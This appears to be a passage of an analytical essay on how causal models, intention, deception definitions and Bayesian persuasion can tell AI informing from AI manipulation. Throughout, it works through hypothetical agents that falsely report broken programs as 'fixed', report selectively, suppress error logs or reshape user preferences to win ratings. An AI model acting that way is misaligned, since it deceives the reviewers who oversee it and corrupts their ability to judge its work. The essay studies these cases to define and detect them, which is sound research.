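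This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His learned approval also came from classifiers that predicted intended and cheating behaviour, so someone had to specify beforehand which behaviour counted as cheating.

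*MONA* states that its method doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, for example through sycophancy. If we treat the repair and the report as separate steps, the method removes the agent's incentive to sabotage a test now so that a false report will go undetected later. It can also reward careful work if the reviewer can recognise it as it happens. But if the program is still broken when the agent reaches the reporting step, writing "fixed" still earns 0.9, while admitting the failure earns 0.1.

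## The view that the agent's intentions and beliefs make the difference

An agent that writes "fixed" about a broken program affects the reviewer through the same causal paths as one that honestly writes "fixed" about a working program. Many people would say the difference lies in what the agent was trying to do. A manipulator tries to make the reviewer err or exploits a weakness to influence them, and an agent that merely informs does neither. If they are right, a causal model must include the agent's aims and beliefs to identify manipulation.

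A definition based on paths alone covers too much. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) attributes a manipulation incentive to any agent that can gain reward by influencing someone's decision and can also affect that person's reward. A good teacher who is paid by results fits this description. Later definitions, some by Ward, add conditions about intention and belief.

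### When an agent intends an outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone who intends an outcome would have acted differently if the action had made no difference to it. They compare an action a with a reference set of alternatives. The agent intends to affect a variable by doing a if the variable belongs to a set O that meets two conditions:

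1. Some alternative a′ in the reference set would be at least as good as a if the variables in O kept the values that a gives them, so that E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, O as under a)].
2. No smaller set of variables meets the first condition.

The expectations use the agent's own beliefs. O can contain several variables because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The second condition excludes side effects.

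Suppose the repair agent works carelessly and always writes "fixed", which earns 0.90. Working carelessly but reporting truthfully would earn 0.50. If the reviewer's belief were 0.9 either way, truthful reporting would also earn 0.90, so the agent intends to affect the belief. If the repair were the same either way, truthful reporting would still earn 0.50, so the agent doesn't intend to affect the repair.

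An agent that can only report truthfully chooses to work carefully, which gets it 0.82 rather than the 0.50 it would get for careless work. Careless work would also get 0.82 if either the reviewer's belief or the repair were guaranteed, so the agent intends to affect both.

To intend a particular outcome, the agent must also believe that the outcome is possible and that no other possible value of the variable would be better for the agent. A surgeon who attempts a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death.

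Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find a fault in that last requirement. They imagine a recommender that tries to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender, though the recommender can't cause it. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep.

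The replacement ties intentions to settings, where a setting gives a value to every chance variable. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with some settings, and the present setting is among those paired with this outcome.
2. Some alternative policy would have been at least as good if those outcomes had been guaranteed in those settings.
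3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would do.

To apply this to the repair example, treat the random draw as a number from 1 to 10. Careless work fixes the program on draws 1 to 5, and careful work fixes it on draws 1 to 9. The baseline is an agent that works carelessly and reports truthfully. Compared with that baseline, the careless agent that always writes "fixed" intentionally causes a belief of 0.9 on draws 6 to 10, the draws that leave its program broken. The careful, truthful agent intentionally causes the same belief on draws 6 to 9, where its extra care made the program work.

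This improves on the diagram, but it doesn't show that the first agent aims at the reviewer's error. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so an agent can intend only what lies on a path to its utility. The rating depends on the reviewer's confidence, not on whether that confidence is mistaken. The agent would get the same rating if the program happened to work, so the error is a side effect. Most liars are probably like this. A seller who hides a fault in a car wants the sale and has no separate wish for the buyer to be wrong.

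### When an agent deceives

The definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, doesn't require an agent to want the error for its own sake. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for structural causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one agent. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

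1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

In this behavioural sense, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false.

Suppose the reviewer has to decide whether to put the repaired program into use. After reading "fixed", they put it into use, as they would if they had seen it work. If they had seen it fail, they would have refused. So they believe the program works. The agent that always writes "fixed" doesn't believe this, because it would write the same word after seeing the program fail. When the program is broken, the agent meets all three conditions.

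The third condition separates a lie from an honest mistake. Two agents might, for example, rely on a testing tool that passes every program, a fault the reviewer doesn't know about. One agent trusts the tool, while the other has discovered the fault. Both write "fixed" every time, but only the second agent is deceiving the reviewer, because the first believes what it writes. If each saw the program fail, only the first would admit it.

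The behavioural test also misses some differences in belief. An agent that writes "fixed" regardless of what it observes counts as not believing what it writes, whether it privately expects success or failure.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game that resembles the case of an agent that works carefully and then automatically reports "fixed". A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat.

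The defender earns 2.9 on average by always defending and 2.8 by following the honest policy of retreating when weak. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3.0, so the defender intends to prevent the attack, and it deceives the attacker when it is weak. The attacker's policy is still the best available response and is right nine times in ten. By the same reasoning, a careful agent that always writes "fixed" deceives the reviewer on draw 10, even though the reviewer's confidence is correct on average.

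A check for deception can also be more selective than deleting a causal path. In a second game, an agent sees a hidden number and reports on it to a target, who then bets on the number. The agent usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong bet. Sahbane and colleagues trained one agent with a path-specific objective that cut the link from its report to the bet. This agent learned nothing, since the bet was its only source of reward. They trained another with a "shield" that rejected any policy meeting the three conditions. That agent learned to report honestly and did as well as an honest agent can.

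The evidence is slight, as Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge. Each game has a single step and an easily calculated solution, and the shield tests every possible setting, which may not be feasible in larger problems. Somebody also has to supply the shield with a proposition to check and a safe policy to start from.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Developers rarely know a trained system's beliefs and goals, so Ward and colleagues also define intention in terms of behaviour. Under this definition, a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with their first definition if the system responds optimally to every change in its environment and prefers its policy to the alternative only when that policy is strictly better for it.

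They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right end. An agent trained on these levels ran to the end even when researchers put the coin in front of it, so it was not running there just to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, did not run to the end when the coin was within reach. By the behavioural definition, only the second agent intended to get the coin.

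Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another conversation, the model was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said it, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead. These are single exchanges, and Ward and colleagues did not count how often the same answers would recur.

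GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either would explain the refusal without the naive conclusion that the model had intended to teach the user.

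Testing a repair agent would raise the same problem. If the agent learns that the reviewer will approve the program regardless, and then admits that the program is broken, it may have been writing "fixed" earlier to win approval. But it could also have admitted this because the news made it suspect a test.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise existing definitions of manipulation along four dimensions. A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm compares how the person fares with how they would have fared otherwise.

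Suppose the reviewer in the repair example assumes that agents report what they find. The four dimensions then describe two of the agents as follows.

| Dimension | Careful, truthful agent | Careless agent that always writes "fixed" |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change the reviewer's belief | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to change the belief | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Low | High, since the reviewer doesn't know that the report ignores the program |
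| Harm | None from the report | The reviewer relies on a broken program half the time |

Carroll and colleagues see problems with every dimension. An incentive to manipulate is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it, nor is it necessary, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. A definition that left out intent would count such accidents as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. Assessing harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad, and that becomes politically contentious when the changes concern opinions. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid this decision, but it would classify a tutoring system as manipulative for ordering exercises so that students learn more mathematics.

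Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities, for example by lying or by playing on desires or mental shortcuts. Covertness is therefore much of what separates manipulation from persuasion. Susser and colleagues don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly is, since it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. They add that manipulation can still be justified if it does enough good.

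### Honest approval and selective truth

An honest agent that works for approval is a problem for any definition that relies on intention alone, because it wants the reviewer to be confident, just as a liar does. The definition of deception also depends on whether the reviewer's belief is true and whether the agent shares it. The honest agent is therefore not deceptive, because it causes either a true belief or, if it has made a mistake, a false belief that it holds itself.

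A true report can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes. The three conditions can handle a case like this if the target ends up with a definite false belief. Suppose a program passes eight tests and fails two essential ones, and the agent mentions only the eight. If the reviewer concludes that the program works, the agent has deceived them, even though everything it reported was true.

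The answer is less clear if the program does work despite the two failures. The reviewer is then right about the program but wrong if they think the eight tests are representative, so whether the agent deceived them depends on which belief is checked. All reports leave something out, and almost any omission leaves someone with a false belief about some detail, so a designer has to decide which false beliefs matter. The passenger may not have a definite false belief at all, since they may know roughly how safe flying is and still be too frightened to board.

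### Influence without an aim

A trained system might shift people's judgments without aiming at anything. Carroll and colleagues discuss the suggestion that language models sound authoritative even when they are wrong because human raters approved of that tone. If such a model would keep the same tone even when approval was guaranteed, then by the behavioural definition it doesn't intend to get approval, much as the first CoinRun agent didn't intend to get the coin. But if training reinforced the tone because it won raters' approval, the tone didn't arise by accident.

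A defender of the view could look for the aim in the training process. Ward and colleagues, in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, consider how a system's internals would differ if its developers retrained it with raters who gave feedback differently. If raters had ignored tone, training would presumably have produced a less authoritative model. This shows the influence is systematic. But the same is true of honest habits, because training would stop reinforcing accuracy if raters ignored it.

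Others do not require a manipulator to aim at manipulation. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who requires only that a manipulator pursue some goal and be reckless about the means. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* concentrates on influence that is not accidental, including that of recommender systems and generative AI. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk describes manipulators as indifferent, meaning that they do not choose their method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. For example, someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to need not want anybody to believe it.

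The agent that always writes "fixed" is better described as indifferent to the truth than as aiming at error. This description also doesn't require finding a plan inside the system. But it still requires an account of what counts as revealing a reason, which the causal model doesn't contain.

### Open pressure

Some influence is open and still seems manipulative. *(Online) Manipulation*, an earlier paper by Klenk, collects examples from other philosophers. In one, a father doesn't want his daughter to travel to New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a man competes for a promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse, which she does.

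Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others are usually trying, and failing, to hide what they are doing. They argue that a target who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other. This may explain some guilt trips, but not the second example, where the rival hid nothing and the victim's knowledge didn't protect her.

Covertness is still attractive because it distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. Klenk argues that if the target knows about the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if they go along unwillingly, the influence looks like coercion. His alternative to covertness is careless influence, which he later renamed indifference.

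A repair agent could openly pressure a reviewer by telling them, truthfully, that rejecting the program will cost a colleague their bonus. The reviewer knows the program may be broken and approves it out of pity. The agent intended the approval but caused no false belief, so it didn't deceive anyone. Most people would object because a colleague's bonus is a bad reason to approve a program. Yet Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking also work through emotion, and few people call those manipulative. Both appeals are open and intentional, so calling only one manipulative requires a view about which emotions should influence which decisions.

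### Whether covertness depends on social norms

The reader of Ward and colleagues' post who objected that almost anything plays on somebody's biases also doubted that anyone can classify influence as covert without relying on subjective opinion or arbitrary social norms. The best reply is Susser and colleagues' definition, which counts an influence as covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Under this definition, covertness is a fact about the target and doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of the influence.

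Experimenters can investigate such facts by revealing the influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. It studies whether an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation can counter the manipulation's effects, measured by changes in belief.

In the repair example, suppose the reviewer learns exactly how carefully an agent works and how it reports. For the careless agent that always writes "fixed", the reviewer's confidence after a favourable report should fall from 0.9 to 0.5. For the careful, truthful agent, it should rise to 1. For the careful agent that always writes "fixed", disclosure should leave it at 0.9, even though this agent deceives the reviewer one time in ten by the three conditions. A test for hidden influence and a test for deception can therefore give different results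 for the same behaviour.

The reply still relies partly on norms. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be unaware of how a system decides, how developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and it is unclear which kinds of ignorance matter. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network produces its answers, so under a strict standard all its influence would count as covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* counts hidden objectives as covert, but a reviewer may know that an agent wants a high rating and still not know that its report is false. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. That seems about right, because one can measure what people know but not what they were entitled to know.

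### The choice of alternatives

A similar judgment enters the definition of intention through the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that this set may need to include what society regards as the moral choice. In their example, a man can save two people and ruin his shoes, save one person and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing, and he saves one. Compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save that person, but if the reference set includes saving two, he also intends to spare his shoes.

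The verdict on the careful agent that always writes "fixed" also depends on which alternative policy it is compared with, even though the agent, its beliefs and its utility stay the same. If the only alternative is to work carelessly and write "fixed", both policies earn 0.90, so the agent had no reason to prefer its own and intends nothing. If the alternative is to work carefully and report truthfully, the agent intends the reviewer's false confidence on draw 10.

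Truthful reporting is arguably the right comparison, because the reviewer asked for a report to learn about the program. That is a good reason, but it comes from the report's purpose, not the agent's psychology. It also works best when there is only one truthful report to give. The agent with eight passed tests and two failed ones could list all ten results, mention only the failures, or explain which failures matter. All of these reports are truthful, and someone has to choose one as the comparison before asking what the agent intended by leaving the failures out.

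## The view that informing means making judgments follow the facts

A designer could ignore the agent's psychology and look only at how its reports affect the reviewer. On this view, an agent informs the reviewer if it makes their belief depend more closely on whether the program works, and manipulates them if it weakens that dependence. Lang and colleagues similarly call behaviour "informing" if it makes a person's estimate of the agent's performance more accurate, and "misleading" if it makes the estimate less accurate.

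One can check this by intervention. Set the program to working, then to broken, and compare what the reviewer believes in each case.

| What the agent does | Belief if the program works | Belief if it is broken | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful report | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Always "fixed" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Demonstration | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Truthful and automatic reports have the same arrows in a causal diagram but different functions relating the variables, so this view needs the full causal model. But it doesn't require anyone to know what the agent thinks or intends, or to label an arrow as forbidden. A developer could plant faults in some of the programs and see whether the reviewers' confidence falls.

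The difference in the last column is the same for silence as for always writing "fixed", although most people would say that lying is worse. To distinguish them, the view needs a second criterion, which is whether the reviewer's belief is right on average. When the work is careless, silence leaves the reviewer with the right degree of confidence and an automatic "fixed" does not. When the work is careful, the automatic "fixed" makes the belief more accurate than silence does, although the belief still doesn't depend on the program. So "closer dependence" and "greater accuracy" lead to different verdicts on the careful agent that always writes "fixed", which was already the hardest case for the other definitions.

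It also matters whether the message or the belief has to follow the facts. The statistician David Blackwell's standard comparison applies to messages, and it counts one message as at least as informative as another if somebody who had only the first could generate the second from it. Anyone with a truthful report can produce an automatic "fixed" by ignoring the report, but nobody can recover the truthful report from the automatic one. By this standard, a truthful report and a demonstration are equally informative, since both reveal the program's condition without error. A report that always states the opposite of the truth is just as informative, because a reader who knew this could reverse it. The demonstration does better in the table only because this reviewer trusts it more. A designer who wants beliefs to follow the facts therefore has to know how the reviewer interprets messages, as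 well as how the agent produces them.

### A judge who reasons correctly

A reviewer who takes reports at face value is easy to mislead. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an agent can steer even a reviewer who knows how the agent gathers its evidence and draws the right conclusions from it.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation.

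Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that finds against every guilty defendant and also against three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it finds against

30 + (3/7 × 70) = 60.

Half of those 60 are guilty, so after a finding of guilt the judge puts the probability of guilt at 30/60 = 0.5, and she convicts. After a finding of innocence, she knows that the defendant is innocent.

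No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions, because the judge will convict a group of defendants only if at least half of them are guilty, and only 30 of the 100 are. Bayes' rule requires her beliefs to average to her prior belief, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction on the beliefs a sender can produce in a rational receiver. The prosecutor can't raise the judge's average belief in guilt, but he can make her belief reach 0.5 as often as possible.

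| Investigation | Convictions | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

It is hard to say whether the prosecutor informs the judge or manipulates her. He informs her compared with no investigation, because her belief in guilt follows the facts more closely. It was 0.3 for every defendant, and it now averages 0.5 for guilty defendants and about 0.21 for innocent ones. Her beliefs are also well calibrated, meaning that among all the cases in which she holds a given belief, the share of guilty defendants matches it (Kamenica 2019, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*). Yet her verdicts are no better than before. She still makes 30 mistakes per 100 defendants, but they are now convictions of innocent people instead of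 acquittals of guilty ones.

Compared with full disclosure, the same investigation weakens the connection between the judge's belief and the facts. The model contains both comparisons and gives no basis for preferring either. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption about what the prosecutor owes the judge. American law partly answers this by requiring prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, but that rule doesn't cover which tests he should order.

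A defender of the view could say that this is persuasion, not manipulation, because the judge knows everything about the method and holds no false belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it persuasion too, but they describe the sender as choosing information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit".

### When selective evidence pays

The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict jumps from acquittal to conviction when the judge's belief in guilt reaches 0.5. In the repair example, the rating equals the reviewer's belief, so there is no jump to exploit. A reviewer who knew how carefully the agent works and how it reports would give an average rating of 0.5 for careless work and 0.9 for careful work, whatever reporting rule the agent used. Lang and colleagues make the same point about human feedback in general. An ideal reasoner who knew the agent's policy exactly would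 rate it correctly on average even without observing anything, though they consider this assumption unrealistic.

Selective evidence starts to benefit an agent once the reviewer has to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the reviewer uses a program only if they are at least 90% confident that it works. If half of a careless agent's programs work, a perfect test would get that half approved. The agent does better with a test that passes every working program and one in nine broken ones. The reviewer is then exactly 90% confident in any program that passes, and approves 55.6% of the agent's programs. If 90% of a careful agent's programs work, that agent does best with no test, because the reviewer is already confident enough to approve everything. A perfect test would lead them to reject one program in ten.

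More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that what the sender should reveal depends on how its payoff varies with the receiver's belief. Full disclosure is best for the sender if the payoff curve is convex (bends upwards everywhere), while revealing nothing is best if it is concave (bends downwards everywhere). By deciding how ratings turn into rewards, developers therefore also affect whether an agent gains from informing a well-informed reviewer.

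The prosecutor cannot hide or alter a result once he has it, but an agent that writes its own reports can. That freedom wouldn't help the prosecutor against a judge like this one. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can't commit to honest reporting never gains more than one who can, so 60% is the most that any prosecutor could achieve. The agent in the original repair example does better because its reviewer doesn't know that it always writes "fixed".

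### Accurate data and a false explanation

The judge ends up with correct probabilities, but *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) describes a sender who can give people a false belief using only accurate data. The sender chooses which variables to disclose and proposes a causal diagram that connects them. The receiver sees the complete, true statistics for those variables. A "naïve" receiver accepts any diagram that fits the data, while a "sophisticated" one accepts a causal claim only if it holds in every diagram of the disclosed variables that fits the data.

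Their main example is a business school that wants people to believe that an MBA raises earnings. Suppose that it doesn't. Ability and social skills make people more likely to take the degree and also more likely to earn well. Work experience raises earnings too, but has no connection with who takes the degree. The school publishes data on degrees, earnings and experience, and a sophisticated employee reasons as follows:

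1. Degrees and earnings are correlated, so there must be some connection between them.
2. Experience and earnings are correlated, but experience and degrees are not. If high earnings led people to take the degree, experience would be correlated with degrees as well, because experience goes with high earnings.
3. Among people with the same earnings, experience and degrees are correlated. This is the pattern one expects when two separate causes affect the same outcome.

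The only diagram of the three variables that fits is degree → earnings ← experience. The employee concludes that the degree raises earnings, which is false.

An employer who knows better will have trouble correcting this belief. Even if the employer reveals the role of ability, social skills will keep degrees and earnings correlated among people of equal ability. The employee will go on believing that degrees cause earnings until the employer has disclosed every common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that it is often much easier to establish a causal claim than to dispel one. They also prove that if earnings caused degrees, no choice of variables would let the sender convince a sophisticated receiver that degrees cause earnings.

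The employee is less sophisticated than the name suggests, because they consider only diagrams made of variables they know about. Few people can list the variables they haven't been told about, but someone who allowed for an undisclosed cause of both degrees and earnings could explain the same data without the degree affecting earnings, and would suspend judgment.

A repair agent could use the same method to make its extra checks look valuable. Suppose the checks achieve nothing, but simple programs are more likely to work and also leave the agent more time for checking. If the agent discloses how many checks it ran, which programs worked and how reliable each server was, the reviewer may conclude that the checks caused the success. The reviewer's beliefs about those three things all follow the facts. Only their belief about what caused the success is wrong, and the criterion detects the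 error only if someone has listed that belief among those that ought to be right.

### Ratings from a person who sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues study what happens when developers train an agent on ratings from someone who can't see everything it does. They measure separately how far the person overestimates and underestimates the agent's performance, then compare the policy that gets the highest ratings with the one that performs best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better than the best policy and the person overestimates it more. It shows *overjustification* if the person underestimates it less than the best policy but it performs worse.

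Lang and colleagues prove that when the best policy doesn't get the highest rating, the policy that does must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

One of their examples can produce either failure, depending on how trusting the user is. An assistant has installed the programming language Python and can try to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 to the user and failure is worth −1. By default, the log records only errors, so if it doesn't mention NumPy, either the installation succeeded or the assistant never tried. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success, and we can suppose that reading it lowers the value to the user by 1. The last two columns show how valuable each option looks to a user who thinks there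 is a 10% or a 90% chance that the installation succeeded when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Tries, with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The default log is best for the user, but the assistant never learns to produce it. With a suspicious user, it learns to produce the long log, and with a trusting user, it learns not to install NumPy at all. In experiments by Lang and colleagues, standard training led to each of these behaviors at the corresponding level of trust.

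The trusting user is misled without reading a single false statement, and the criterion correctly counts this against the assistant. The suspicious user is a problem for the view that informing people is always good, because the long log makes their belief follow the facts perfectly but leaves them worse off. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, which leaves the advisor well informed but with no time to discuss what to do next.

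Suspicion doesn't reliably protect people from hidden failures either. In the case where an assistant can suppress error messages, suppose that making no attempt is worth 1, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. A user who is 80% sure that a clean log hides a failure values it at

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.8,

which is still better than −4. The assistant therefore learns to hide its errors from someone who strongly suspects that it does.

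Developers could try to correct for what the person can't see. If they know exactly which observations lead to which beliefs, they can look for a reward function that, combined with those beliefs, explains the person's ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. The correction found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck, and the standard method found it in none. The correction can fail because a rating reflects only an average over the situations the person can't tell apart. If a reviewer gives the same rating to every program reported as "fixed", developers can't tell from those ratings how much worse the reviewer would consider a program they knew was broken.

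### When hiding information helps

The examples so far involve an agent whose interests differ from those of the person it reports to. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants, though it may have to learn what that is. They define interfering with the human's observations as taking an action that gives the human less information, in Blackwell's sense, than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They find that even this assistant should sometimes interfere.

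In the main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The user can't see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system, but the assistant can. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. A user who picks at random from the full list succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the user always succeeds.

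Whether this counts as withholding information depends on what the user knows. On its own, removing an entry makes the list less informative about which versions are available. But a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer that every remaining version is compatible, which the full list would not have revealed. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. They prove that if the user and the assistant both play optimally, the assistant never needs a policy that interferes, even though in some situations every optimal policy includes individual actions that interfere.

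The shortened list is a problem for the truth-tracking view because it leaves the user worse informed about which versions exist and better informed about which will work. It counts as helpful only because compatibility matters more for the task. The choice is easy here, but in general somebody has to decide which facts an evaluator's beliefs should follow. A contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion about applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI, suggests including only considerations that bear on a particular question. Even then, the contributor expects that defining the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases.

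Emmons and colleagues show that the assistant doesn't need to interfere here if it can simply tell the user which versions are compatible. They add that real communication takes time and effort, and that people and assistants won't always understand each other.

Hiding information can also help people who make mistakes. In another example, a user chooses between two options for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option. Emmons and colleagues assume that the odds of choosing the better option are e^d, where d is the difference in expected value between the two.

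| What the user reads | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary (the better option is worth 4 on average) | 98% | 3.93 |
| Full manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

The user does slightly better with less information. Emmons and colleagues attribute this to a long manual being easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. In the formula, the loss comes from users who learn that little is at stake and then choose carelessly. Whether real people behave this way is an open question, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

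A simulation tested an extreme version of this idea. A person picks one of five products after seeing one of each product's two attributes. The assistant knows the other attribute for two of the products, and it can make products look worthless to the person. When the person chooses almost at random, the assistant's best strategy is to make four of the five products look worthless, which in effect makes the choice for them. The outcome is better on average, but the person's judgment no longer affects it. A designer who cares only about outcomes would accept this, but not one who wants people to judge for themselves.

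### Ratings that express a preference

The truth-tracking view works best when the evaluator is judging a matter of fact. Suppose the agent writes two working repairs for a program, one short and one with long explanatory comments, and the reviewer rates the short one higher. No intervention on the repair will show whether this rating is correct, because it expresses the reviewer's preference.

A developer could ask the reviewer separately whether the program works and how much they like it, and apply the criterion only to the first answer. This would help with many tasks, but some judgments combine fact and preference. For example, whether code is "easy to maintain" depends partly on how often future changes will break it and partly on what the people who maintain it find tedious.

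A defender could also reply that a preference is a fact about the reviewer, so a rating is accurate if it reports what they really want. But an agent might then have a reason to mislead the reviewer about the world to get a more revealing answer. Emmons and colleagues imagine a user choosing between two computers in a cluster. The user cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both computers have ordinary processors, so if the assistant displays them honestly, the user's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant disguises one as a graphics machine, it can learn the more important preference from the user's choice and use it to schedule later jobs. The assistant could avoid the disguise by asking, though Emmons and colleagues note that repeated questions become a burden when there are many decisions.

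The reply also assumes that the preference exists before the agent influences it. Lang and colleagues make this assumption explicit by giving their evaluator a fixed reward function. But an agent can change what a person wants, as in the case of the agent that talked a father into preferring banking for his child. The father's later ratings would accurately reflect his new preference, so checking their accuracy wouldn't show whether the agent did anything wrong.

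## The argument that one causal model can describe both help and manipulation

When an agent changes what a person wants, the person would judge that change differently before and after it. The father who wanted his child to become a doctor would object to an agent persuading him to prefer banking for the child, but once persuaded, he would approve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that someone has to decide which of these views counts, and that the mathematics of the case may not settle the matter.

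The argument assumes a designer who knows every function in the model, including how the person would rate each action before and after the change, so it doesn't rely on missing information. "Structure" here therefore means the arrows together with their functions. If the two together are not enough to distinguish help from manipulation, neither are the arrows alone, because they contain less information.

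### A reward function that the agent can change

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a whole family of them, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. The cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A DR-MDP consists of

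- a set of states of the world
- a set of cognitive states
- a set of actions
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next world state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ.

An action can therefore change the world, the person or both. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever the best available learning method would infer from someone in that state. They don't claim this captures the person's real interests, and they doubt anyone could obtain a function that did. Developers would have to correct for every bias in the person's feedback or put the person into an ideal state of mind before asking for feedback.

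A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H),

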